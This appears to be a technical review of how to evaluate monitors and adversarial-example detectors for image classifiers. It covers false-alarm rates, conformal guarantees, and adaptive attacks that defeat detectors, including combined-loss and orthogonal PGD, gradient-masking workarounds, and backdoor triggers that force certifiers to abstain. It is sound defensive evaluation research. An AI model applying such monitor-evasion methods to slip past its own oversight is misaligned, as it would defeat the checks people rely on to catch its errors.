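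*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. When Arp and colleagues surveyed researchers whose papers they had reviewed, 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in security papers.

A monitor that looks for all classification errors has an easier task, because errors are much more common than attacks. If the classifier gets 7% of a million images wrong, the same detection and false positive rates give 66,500 true alarms and 46,500 false ones. But with a camera that takes 30 images a second, the monitor would still raise about 5,000 false alarms an hour.

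### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Security researchers often choose a tolerable false positive rate and report the share of attacks the detector catches at that rate. Detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely on this measure. For example, one detector might score half of all attacks above every clean image and give the rest the same spread of scores as clean images. Another might spread its attack scores evenly among those of the top-scoring half of clean images. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first catches about 50% of attacks and the second catches 2%.

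*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the best detectors of malicious text prompts by threshold-free measures were not always the best at low false positive rates. Arp and colleagues recommend calculating the area under the curve only up to a false positive rate that people could handle in practice. Counting alarms per day is more concrete still. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, reports that its full system detected 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. It recommends fixing thresholds in advance and including held-out types of attack in every evaluation.

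*TERMon* sets alarm thresholds for an image classifier by recording the normal range of eight features on clean images. It raises an alarm if any feature is out of range. To keep the total false positive rate near 1%, each range leaves out only the most extreme 0.125% of values. The measured rate on new clean images was 1.03%. Dividing the 1% among eight features makes each check less sensitive. On images with severely altered contrast, one feature alone caught 82% at a false positive rate of 1%, while all eight together caught 76%.

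At this setting, *TERMon* flagged 16.1% of successful PGD images and 1.3% of successful FGSM images. The average is 8.7%, but an attacker who tried both would choose FGSM, which the monitor flags barely more often than clean images. Because the attacker chooses the attack, the lowest detection rate is the relevant one. An average over conditions can be useful for a natural threat if it reflects how often each condition occurs. A later section describes a re-evaluation that reports attack success at a fixed false positive rate.

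### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set the threshold from clean images and come with a proof about the false positive rate. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain the approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. Engineers first set aside n clean images that played no part in training, and calculate an alarm score for each. These images form the calibration set. A new image with alarm score s then gets a p-value:

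p = (1 + number of calibration images with a score of s or higher) / (n + 1)

The monitor rejects the image if p is at most α, the chosen false positive rate. With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, it rejects an image if no more than nine of them score at least as high. A new clean image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This bound holds for any score, even one that detects threats poorly. It requires only that new clean images and calibration images are exchangeable, as they are when all are drawn at random from the same source.

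Very low false positive rates require many calibration images. With n images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 images.

The 1% is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 999 images, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) therefore chooses a stricter threshold, so that the limit holds with a stated probability. With 999 calibration images, the rate will stay below 1% with 95% confidence if the monitor rejects an image only when no more than four of the calibration images score at least as high. Novello and colleagues made a similar correction to results from OpenOOD. To be 99% sure of not underestimating the false positive rate, they had to lower most AUROCs by one or two percentage points, which is often more than the gap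 between the leading methods.

The limit on false alarms still holds for clean images when an attacker alters others. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows the unusual inputs to come from any distributions, as long as the clean ones match the calibration set. But the limit does not determine how many attacks the monitor catches. A monitor that rejected 1% of images at random would also satisfy a 1% limit.

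Under OMS scoring, a detector should accept a foggy image that the classifier gets right. But foggy images do not match a calibration set of clear images, so the 1% limit no longer applies to them. Adding more clear images to the set would not help. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats such shifts as a separate source of error, and suggests detecting them with statistical tests and correcting for them by reweighting the data.

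Conformal prediction can also guarantee a limit on errors. In its standard form, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. A monitor could accept the classifier's label only if it is the sole label in the set. An accepted label would then be wrong only when the set lacks the true label, so accepted errors could make up at most α of all images.

This guarantee fails under attack because altered images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites earlier work by Gendler and colleagues showing that changes within an L2 budget are enough to break the guarantee.

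Robust versions restore the guarantee by allowing for the worst change an attacker could make within a stated budget. Some average the scores over many noisy copies of the image, and others use formal verification to bound how far an attack could move the scores, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025). This tends to make the prediction sets larger, so a monitor that accepts an image only when its set contains a single label would reject more images. The guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed the budget, and it holds only on average over randomly drawn images. If α is 5%, an attacker who can choose which image to alter can search for one of the 5% on which the method fails.

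### Thresholds that change during use

Another approach is to adjust the threshold once real inputs arrive. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) does this without labels by splitting the scores of a batch of incoming images into two groups at the point that minimizes variation within the groups, a rule known as Otsu's method. The rule makes sense if the batch has plenty of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Used alone on a batch of only clean images whose scores form a bell curve, it would split the curve down the middle and reject about half of them. A single attacked image in a large batch would hardly move the threshold.

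*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) uses human labels to set the threshold instead, because a threshold set on clean images doesn't control the miss rate. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, methods in OpenOOD that accepted 95% of clean images also accepted between 32% and 91% of unfamiliar ones.

In their system, people label every rejected image and a random 20% of the accepted ones. Each unfamiliar image found among the accepted ones counts as five, to account for the unchecked images. The system then chooses the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the estimated miss rate, plus a safety margin, below 5%. It also retrains the score as examples accumulate, whereas *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) adjusts only the threshold.

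At first the system rejects everything because it has no unfamiliar examples to estimate the miss rate from. Later it kept misses below 5% in the tests where the kind of unfamiliar image stayed the same. These tests used a tuned safety margin instead of the one in the proof, so they support the method but don't directly confirm the theorem.

The proof also assumes that the unfamiliar images keep coming from the same distribution. When Yamada and colleagues switched from easily recognised images to harder ones after 50,000 inputs, the miss rate rose above 5% until the system adapted. An attacker could cause such a switch by submitting obvious attacks until the threshold became more permissive and then sending subtle ones. Rare attacks would also slow the learning. In the experiments, one input in five was unfamiliar, so 100 examples arrived in about 500 inputs. At one attack per 10,000 inputs,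 collecting 100 examples would take about a million inputs.

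## How does the test change when the attacker knows about the detector?

A benchmark on fixed images measures a detector's average failure rate. An attacker who knows about the detector searches for images on which it fails, so the test images depend on the detector. The test should then measure the worst result the attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors this way in 2017 and defeated all of them.

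### Average case and worst case

Let F(x, y) be 1 if the system fails on an image x with true label y, meaning that the classifier gets it wrong and the monitor accepts it. Otherwise F(x, y) is 0. A benchmark that draws its images from a distribution D estimates

average failure rate = E[ F(x, y) ]

where E is the average over images from D. With an attacker, the quantity of interest is

worst-case failure rate = E[ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of F(x + δ, y) ]

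For each image, the maximum is 1 if even one permitted change δ makes the system fail. Suppose a thousand permitted changes to a photograph would fool the classifier, and the monitor rejects 999 of them. The monitor catches 99.9% of the errors if the change is chosen at random, but an attacker who can find the remaining change succeeds every time.

A test with a non-adaptive attack tries only one of the permitted changes on each image, so the measured failure rate may be far below the worst-case rate. An adaptive attack usually gets closer to the worst-case rate, but it can also miss the worst change. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) point out in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that attacking a model can reveal adversarial examples but never prove that there are none.

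After changing a threshold, engineers can rerun the monitor on the same foggy images. They have to recompute adaptive attacks, however, because the attacker's best change to an image depends on the monitor's score and threshold.

Even the worst-case rate is an average over starting images, but an attacker who can also choose the starting image needs only one on which the system fails.

### What the attacker wants

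*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), a paper first presented in 2013, describes attackers by their goal, their knowledge and their capability, meaning what they can change. For example, somebody hiding malware in a PDF file can add content but can't feasibly remove any. For images, researchers usually express capability as a perturbation budget. An attacker on a monitored classifier might have any of three goals:

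- A wrong answer that passes. The classifier mislabels an altered image and the monitor accepts it.
- An unfamiliar image that passes as familiar. The monitor accepts an image from outside the classifier's list of classes.
- A valid image that the monitor rejects, so that the machine stops or slows down.

Getting a wrong answer past the monitor means fooling the classifier and the monitor at once. The other two goals involve only the monitor, because any label for an image of a new class is wrong, and a rejected image's label goes unused. Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define them with an alarm score g and a threshold τ:

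unfamiliar image x: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) ≤ τ

familiar image x: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) > τ

In their driving examples, an attacker could make a foggy road look normal so that the car doesn't slow down, or make a clear road look abnormal so that it brakes for no reason.

### Passing off an unfamiliar image as familiar

Many OOD detectors look for low confidence, so the attacker's task is to raise it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attack such detectors with PGD, using a quantity that compares the logits with their average:

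u(x) = log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ) ) − (z₁ + … + zₖ)/k

The quantity u is smallest when all the logits are equal and the classifier is completely undecided. For three classes, equal logits give 1.10, while logits of 9, 8 and 1 give 3.31. An attacker can raise u to make an unfamiliar image look familiar, or lower it to do the reverse. ODIN alters images in much the same way to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring them, so an attacker only has to go further in that direction.

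*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) also requires that the attacker's change not alter what the image shows. For example, a house number must still be a house number after the attack, because otherwise the detector would be right to accept it.

These attacks are very effective against ordinary detectors. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) tested ODIN with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. ODIN accepted 97.4% of unfamiliar ImageNet photographs that had been altered with a budget of 16, presumably out of 255 brightness levels, so the altered images passed slightly more often than familiar ones.

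Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several detectors with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of PGD. These are the AUROCs for three of them, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data:

| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar images altered | Familiar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ATOM | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
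| HALO | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes when shown images from a large, unrelated collection. The resulting detector separates unaltered images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. After an attacker alters the house numbers, the detector scores almost every one of them as more typical of CIFAR-10 than almost every real CIFAR-10 image.

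Unlike on a fixed set of images, reversing the detector's score would not fix an AUROC of zero here, because an attacker who knows about the detector would reverse the attack too. The reversed score would also rank unaltered images in the wrong order.

Protection against one attack goal may not carry over to another, as the results for ATOM show. ATOM trains on altered unfamiliar images but not on altered familiar ones, and it did much better when the attack altered the unfamiliar images. HALO trains on both and resists both, but its AUROC without an attack is lower. Altering both kinds of image is the hardest test because it effectively doubles the attacker's budget, but the attacker must control everything the camera delivers.

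*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) found the same vulnerability in a detector that measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.14 when the attack altered only unfamiliar images, to 0.47 when it altered only familiar ones, and to 0.03 when it altered both.

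### Forcing the machine to stop

The column for altered familiar images also measures forced rejection, in which an attack makes the detector reject images of known objects. Against outlier exposure, the attack makes ordinary CIFAR-10 images look less familiar to the detector than house numbers do, so any threshold strict enough to reject most house numbers would also reject nearly all the altered images.

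How serious this problem is depends on what happens after an alarm. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) suggest that a self-driving car that detects an attack should slow down, move to the side of the road, stop and wait for instructions. That is a sensible response to an attack meant to make the car misread a sign, but it also lets an attacker stop the car just by triggering the alarm.

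Lorenz and colleagues study forced rejection in systems that use a certifier. This is a program that tries to prove that no change within a budget could alter the classifier's label. When it runs alongside the classifier, it acts as a monitor, and the system abstains if it finds no proof. A fallback, such as a simpler model or a person, then has to decide. If a is the share of inputs on which the system abstains, the average cost per input is

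c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback

They estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an image. If the model takes 1 unit of time per image and a person classifies the images it abstains on, abstaining on 6% of images averages 61 units per image, and abstaining on all of them averages 1,001.

An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor that makes the network respond to a trigger. In one experiment with a digit classifier, the trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of the image. On clean digits, the certifier could guarantee that 94.1% of the labels would stay the same under L∞ changes of up to 0.05. With the square added, it could guarantee none, even though the classifier still labelled 98.6% of the digits correctly. A system that required the guarantee would have discarded all of those correct labels.

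An attacker with less access can add images to the training data instead. For a traffic-sign classifier, Lorenz and colleagues added 1% more images, each with the square and a random label. With the training method that gave the strongest guarantees, the certifier guaranteed 82.2% of the labels on clean signs and 40.8% on signs with the square, for L∞ changes up to 0.005. This is a less clear case of forced rejection, because the square also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 29.1%, so many of the rejections were justified.

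Both experiments interfere with training, but an attacker could also force a finished certifier to abstain by altering only the image. Suppose the certifier checks changes up to ε, and the nearest image with a different label is 1.5ε away. The system accepts the original image. If the attacker moves the original by ε towards the differently labelled image, the distance shrinks to 0.5ε and no proof is possible, although the label is still correct. To rule this out, the classifier's label would have to stay the same within 2ε of the original.

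The usual way of scoring detectors misses attacks that force a system to reject inputs. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017), for example, counts the rejection of any adversarial example as correct, so a monitor that rejects every slightly altered image gets a perfect score on attacks. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead penalizes rejections that an attacker causes, by an amount that depends on the size of the change to the image. Lorenz and colleagues recommend designing the fallback to handle the system's full load, and would like guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain.

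### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector itself, including its weights, and can compute its gradients.

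The names can be confusing because even a zero-knowledge attacker usually knows everything about the classifier. Meng and Chen call the same three levels black-box, grey-box and white-box, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues use "black-box" for attacks that don't use the target's gradients.

A detector that fails against a zero-knowledge attacker needs no further testing, because better-informed attackers can use the same attack. Passing shows only that the detector recognises that particular attack. MagNet, which checks how well a second network rebuilds an image, withstood the original Carlini-Wagner attack from a zero-knowledge attacker. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that MagNet could not reliably handle attacks that keep the L1 distance small, even when the attacker knew nothing about it.

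OOD detectors can fail at this level. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested them on images made to fool classifiers. On one ImageNet network, four detectors had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.74 for FGSM images, but only about 0.002 for PGD images. PGD can make a classifier extremely confident in its wrong answer, so an attacker who isn't targeting the detector may still fool it if it relies on high confidence or large logits.

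The perfect-knowledge test is the most demanding, because a detector that withstood every attack at this level would also withstand attackers who know less. If the detector fails, the limited-knowledge test shows whether keeping it secret would help. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the limited-knowledge test worth running only when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds.

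An attacker may also not know the image's true label. Miller and colleagues observe that this is the case when somebody intercepts an image on its way to the classifier. The attacker can change the classifier's answer, but if the original answer was wrong, the new one might be right. An attacker who supplies the image does know its label. According to Miller and colleagues, classifying that image correctly has no legitimate use, so detecting the attack matters more than recovering the right answer.

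### Ten detectors against informed attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used the targeted form of their own L2 attack, which looks for the smallest change that works instead of staying within a fixed budget. A high success rate alone therefore means little, because any classifier will fail if the image changes enough. The useful measure is how much more the attacker has to change the image because of the detector.

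To attack a separate detector, they combined it with the classifier into a single function. If Z₁ to Z_N are the classifier's logits and d is the detector's output, which is positive for an alarm, the combined function G has one extra class:

Gᵢ = Zᵢ for the N original classes

G_{N+1} = (d + 1) · (largest Zᵢ)

Suppose the classifier's logits are 9, 8 and 1. If d is 0.5, the extra logit is 13.5 and G returns "adversarial". If d is −0.5, the extra logit is 4.5 and G returns the classifier's own label. An ordinary attack that makes G return a chosen wrong class therefore both fools the classifier and evades the detector.

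The table gives the results by the attacker's level of knowledge, with distances measured as the average L2 distance between the original and altered images. Without a detector, the attack needed a distance of 2.05 on digits. A dash means that Carlini and Wagner reported no such test, in several cases because a test at another knowledge level had already made it unnecessary.

| What the detector uses | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
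|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on digits | Attack always succeeded; distance 2.26 on digits | 98% of attacks succeeded |
| A second network that examines the image | Caught 98% on digits | Attack always succeeded; distance 2.31 on digits | Same as above |
| A second network that examines inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Attack succeeded; distance rose from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 | 84% of attacks succeeded, or 98% with 28% more distance |
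| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded by leaving the later components unchanged | – |
| A classifier that receives only the main components | – | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network | – |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage caught 62% on digits, with 37% false positives | – | – |
| A statistical comparison of two sets of images | Could not tell attacked sets from clean ones | – | – |
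| Density of similar training images in feature space | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Attack succeeded; distance 3.81 on digits | Attack succeeded at the same distance |
| Stability when parts of the network are switched off at random | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeeded; distance 3.68 on digits and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 | 90% of attacks succeeded on digits, or 98% with 15% more distance |
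| Blurring the image before classification | Undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | Attack succeeded with no extra distance | – |

The two detectors at the top of the table show how misleading a zero-knowledge test can be. They recognised about 98% of attacks on digits, yet an informed attacker evaded them every time by moving the image 10% to 13% further. Changing one pixel of a digit from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, and changing four pixels moves it a distance of 2. On CIFAR-10, where these detectors had already done poorly against the unaware attacker, an informed attacker had to move the image less than 5% further.

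Some detectors relied on a quirk of the handwritten-digit dataset. The pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, but ordinary attacks change them slightly. These pixels dominate the last principal components, so a detector that monitors those components detects the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border, and the difference between clean and attacked images disappears. The density detector struggled on CIFAR-10 for a different reason, which is that 80% of attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs.

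The most effective detector switches off parts of the network at random, which raised the distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. Spread evenly over the image, that is only about five of the 256 brightness levels per value, and Carlini and Wagner judged the change imperceptible. The detector still caught 60% of the images from their first attack, and they needed a better loss function to raise the attack's success rate to 98%. The next section covers the danger of stopping at the first attempt.

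Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because they came without source code. They found the one that examines inner layers very hard to train, which may partly explain its poor result against the unaware attacker. The study also used small images and detectors from 2016 and 2017. But the main finding has held for newer designs. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated four later detectors with perfect-knowledge attacks.

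### Is perfect knowledge realistic?

Some defenders reply that real attackers seldom have the detector's weights. Meng and Chen concede that an attacker with perfect knowledge can defeat MagNet, and compare their defence to encryption, where everyone may know the method as long as the key stays secret. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild images, to produce different outputs, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on another. MagNet picks one at random when in use. With this method, accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images rose from 0% against an attacker with perfect knowledge to 80% against one with limited knowledge.

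The comparison with encryption depends on Meng and Chen's stated assumption that an attack made for one autoencoder will rarely work on the others. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this assumption in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for small image changes that would evade all of them at once. They then tried the resulting images on a MagNet with 16 autoencoders that the attack had never used. The attack succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

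Autoencoders trained in the same way on similar data share many weaknesses, unlike encryption keys, where knowing one does not help anyone guess another. Meng and Chen measured 80% accuracy against an attacker who did not fully exploit these shared weaknesses.

Limited knowledge can still make an attack harder. In Carlini and Wagner's tests of the detector with an extra class, an attack on digits needed an average distance of 2.26 with perfect knowledge and 5.3 when it also had to transfer to an unseen classifier. They say that people begin to notice changes at about 3.8. Most of the increase came from hiding the classifier, since an attack on an unseen classifier needed 5.1 even without a detector.

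The 2019 review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* makes a different argument for the defenders. Attackers can learn about a classifier by observing its answers to their inputs, but there are many possible detectors and no standard one, so an attacker's substitute might behave differently from the real detector. The review also reports that a perfect-knowledge attack on the detector from *When Not to Classify* got past both the classifier and the detector on at most about 25% of CIFAR-10 images. If the attack was strong enough, that is much better for the defenders than the results above. But an attacker who could try four images with independent 25% chances would succeed at least once 68% of the time.

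Experiments by Lyons Keenan and colleagues support the view that a poor substitute weakens an attack. The team tested HALO with attacks made for ATD, another robust detector, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and altered house numbers as the unfamiliar data. HALO's AUROC was 0.95 without an attack, 0.82 under an attack made for HALO and 0.90 under the transferred attack. A gradient-free search had about the same effect as the transferred attack. However, ATD works differently from HALO, so this test is weak evidence about an attacker who knows that the target is HALO and trains a copy. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing with a copy of the specific defence.

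An attack can be harder to detect when the attacker knows less about the classifier. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' benchmark, the LID detector caught most PGD images made with the real classifier but missed nearly all of those made with a substitute.

A detector may also be hard to keep secret. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that companies install trained models on smartphones, where attackers may be able to extract them. Attackers might also be able to extract a monitor from a car that anyone can buy. When the model stays on a company's server, the 2019 review recommends not returning a "don't know" answer to a possible attacker, who could use it to test images against the detector. A car that brakes whenever its monitor raises an alarm can't withhold that answer, because the braking reveals it.

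The same argument arises in network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls access to the model's gradients highly unrealistic because outsiders cannot reach these systems or send them queries. It still gives the attacker that access in its tests, since a defence that works under such harsh conditions should be even more useful in practice. The same reasoning applies to image monitors. If a monitor fails the perfect-knowledge test, its security depends on what attackers can find out, and a developer who relies on secrecy should at least show that attacks on a freshly trained copy do not transfer to the original.

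## How can an evaluator tell whether the test attack was strong enough?

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but an attack can fail just because the evaluator searched badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry between attacking a defence and building one.

An evaluator can't try every permitted change to an image. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may shift up or down by as many as 8 brightness levels, the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Evaluators therefore use gradients to search for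 failures, but a weak search can miss failures that a stronger one would find.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to test a defence properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

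### Two conditions at once

The only difficult part of attacking a plain classifier is making it assign the wrong label. Staying within the perturbation budget is easy, because PGD moves the image back within it after each step. A detector adds a second difficulty, because the image must also score below the alarm threshold and there is no simple way to move it back below that threshold.

The usual solution is to add the two objectives together and minimise the total:

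total = classifier loss + λ · detector score

The weight λ sets how much the detector counts. Bryniarski and colleagues explain that the right value is unknown in advance, and that a value that works at the end of the search may not work at the start. Sometimes no value works at all. Here are three invented changes to an image, all within the budget, where each score has to be below zero for the attack to succeed:

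| Change | Classifier score | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −9 | Fails: the label is still correct |
| B | −1 | −1 | Succeeds |
| C | −9 | 1 | Fails: the detector raises an alarm |

The totals are 1 − 9λ for A, −1 − λ for B and −9 + λ for C. B has a lower total than A only if λ is below 0.25, and a lower total than C only if λ is above 4. No weight meets both conditions, so the search always ends at A or C, and the evaluator reports that the detector withstood the attack even though B defeats it.

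Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The attack uses its budget to push one score far below zero, which gains nothing, while the other score stays above zero. To avoid this, their attack works on one objective at each step, which is the classifier if the label is not yet the intended one and the detector otherwise. In the example, a search that did not reward going further below zero would choose B. A second version also picks steps that hardly affect the other objective, because progress against the detector can otherwise undo progress against the classifier.

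### Four detectors tested again

To compare detectors fairly, Bryniarski and colleagues report the success rate at N, or SR@N. They set the detector's threshold so that it rejects N% of clean images, then measure the share of targeted attacks in which the classifier returns the chosen wrong label and the detector accepts the image. If every attacked image gets the chosen label and the detector rejects 6% of them, the success rate is 94%. Fixing the false positive rate at N% prevents a detector from scoring well by rejecting everything.

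They re-tested four published detectors that nobody had fully defeated, assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge of each. The table gives results for the better of their two attack methods at a budget of 0.01, or between two and three of the 256 brightness levels. SPAM was tested on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | What it checks | Original test | SR@5 | SR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
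| Honeypot | Whether the features match a weakness planted during training to lure attackers | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) | Whether a second network finds the inner layers' values suspicious | At most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) | Whether a second classifier, which transforms the image first, gives similar outputs | At most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| SPAM | Statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

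With the more common budget of 8/255, the success rate at a 5% false positive rate was 100% for all four.

The last column is the strongest evidence against the detectors. A success rate above 50% there means that a detector rejects attacked images less often than clean ones, which is worse than rejecting half of all images at random. Only DLA stays below 50%, and a machine that used this setting would have to discard half of its clean images.

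A simple test on a fixed set of FGSM images would not have revealed the problem. When Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the Honeypot system with FGSM, the classifier's accuracy fell to 6%, but the detector's AUROC was 0.994, which would place it among the best detectors in this report.

Even a good attack can make a detector look stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues tested two versions of their attack. Against DLA at the smaller budget, the simpler version succeeded 83% of the time, while the version that protects the other objective succeeded 37% of the time. Against SID, the simpler version did slightly worse. If the team had run only the version that protects the other objective, DLA might have looked partially robust. They discourage others from applying their method without adapting it to the detector.

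The SPAM result is the least direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote the detector, whose original code was hard to use, and replaced its final stage with a small neural network. They also left out a richer set of pixel statistics from the same paper. The result is good evidence against these pixel statistics as a defence, but weaker evidence about the original system. For Honeypot and DLA, they used the designers' models, and the designers confirmed that the attacked images evaded detection.

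### When the gradient is no guide

A search can also fail because the gradient is useless, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a monitor rounds each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

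Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of unusable gradients. Operations such as rounding leave no gradient or a wrong one. Random components give a different gradient on each run. Very long calculations can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. To get a usable gradient, an evaluator can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, average over many random runs, or rewrite the problem to remove the long calculation.

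Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they dismissed a stronger attack, which would account for more of the possible resizings and paddings, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

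One of the seven was LID, the detector based on distances between neighbouring images, which Aldahdooh and colleagues later included in their benchmark. LID's designers had tried their own adaptive attack, and it had failed. Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector using high-confidence adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, which left an accuracy of 5% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

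### Checks on the attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues give a much longer checklist. The most useful checks compare results that should fall in a known order if the attack is working. For instance, a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the attack's success rate should never fall as the budget grows. The check in the last row of the table is on neither list, but it follows from the definition of perturbation waste.

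| Check | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the budget | Success rises | The search gets stuck |
| Remove the budget | Success reaches 100% | The attack contains an error |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do better | The search gets stuck |
| Try random search, other gradient-free attacks and attacks made on a similar model | They rarely succeed where the gradient attack failed | Masked gradients |
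| Fix the monitor's random choices | The attack succeeds more easily | The attack contains an error |
| Remove the detector | The attack succeeds easily | Something other than the detector is blocking the attack |
| Try a new attack on a defence known to be broken | The attack succeeds | The new attack is weak |
| Record both scores for each failed attempt | Neither score is far below zero while the other is above it | Perturbation waste |

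The second check needs a slight change for detectors. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into uniform grey, so a plain classifier can do no better than guessing. A detector could reject the grey image, but an attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the image with a clean photograph of another class that the detector accepts. The attack should therefore still succeed 100% of the time, and a lower measured rate means the attack is faulty.

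Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with perturbations of up to 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without gradients often need far more, sometimes over 100,000 queries. Slowing an attack down doesn't make a defence robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no better than an equally robust one that takes one second.

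An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it, so if a test shows this, its full-access attack was too weak. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that breaks the gradient by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images. Their own full-access attack left the classifier 80% accurate, but adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

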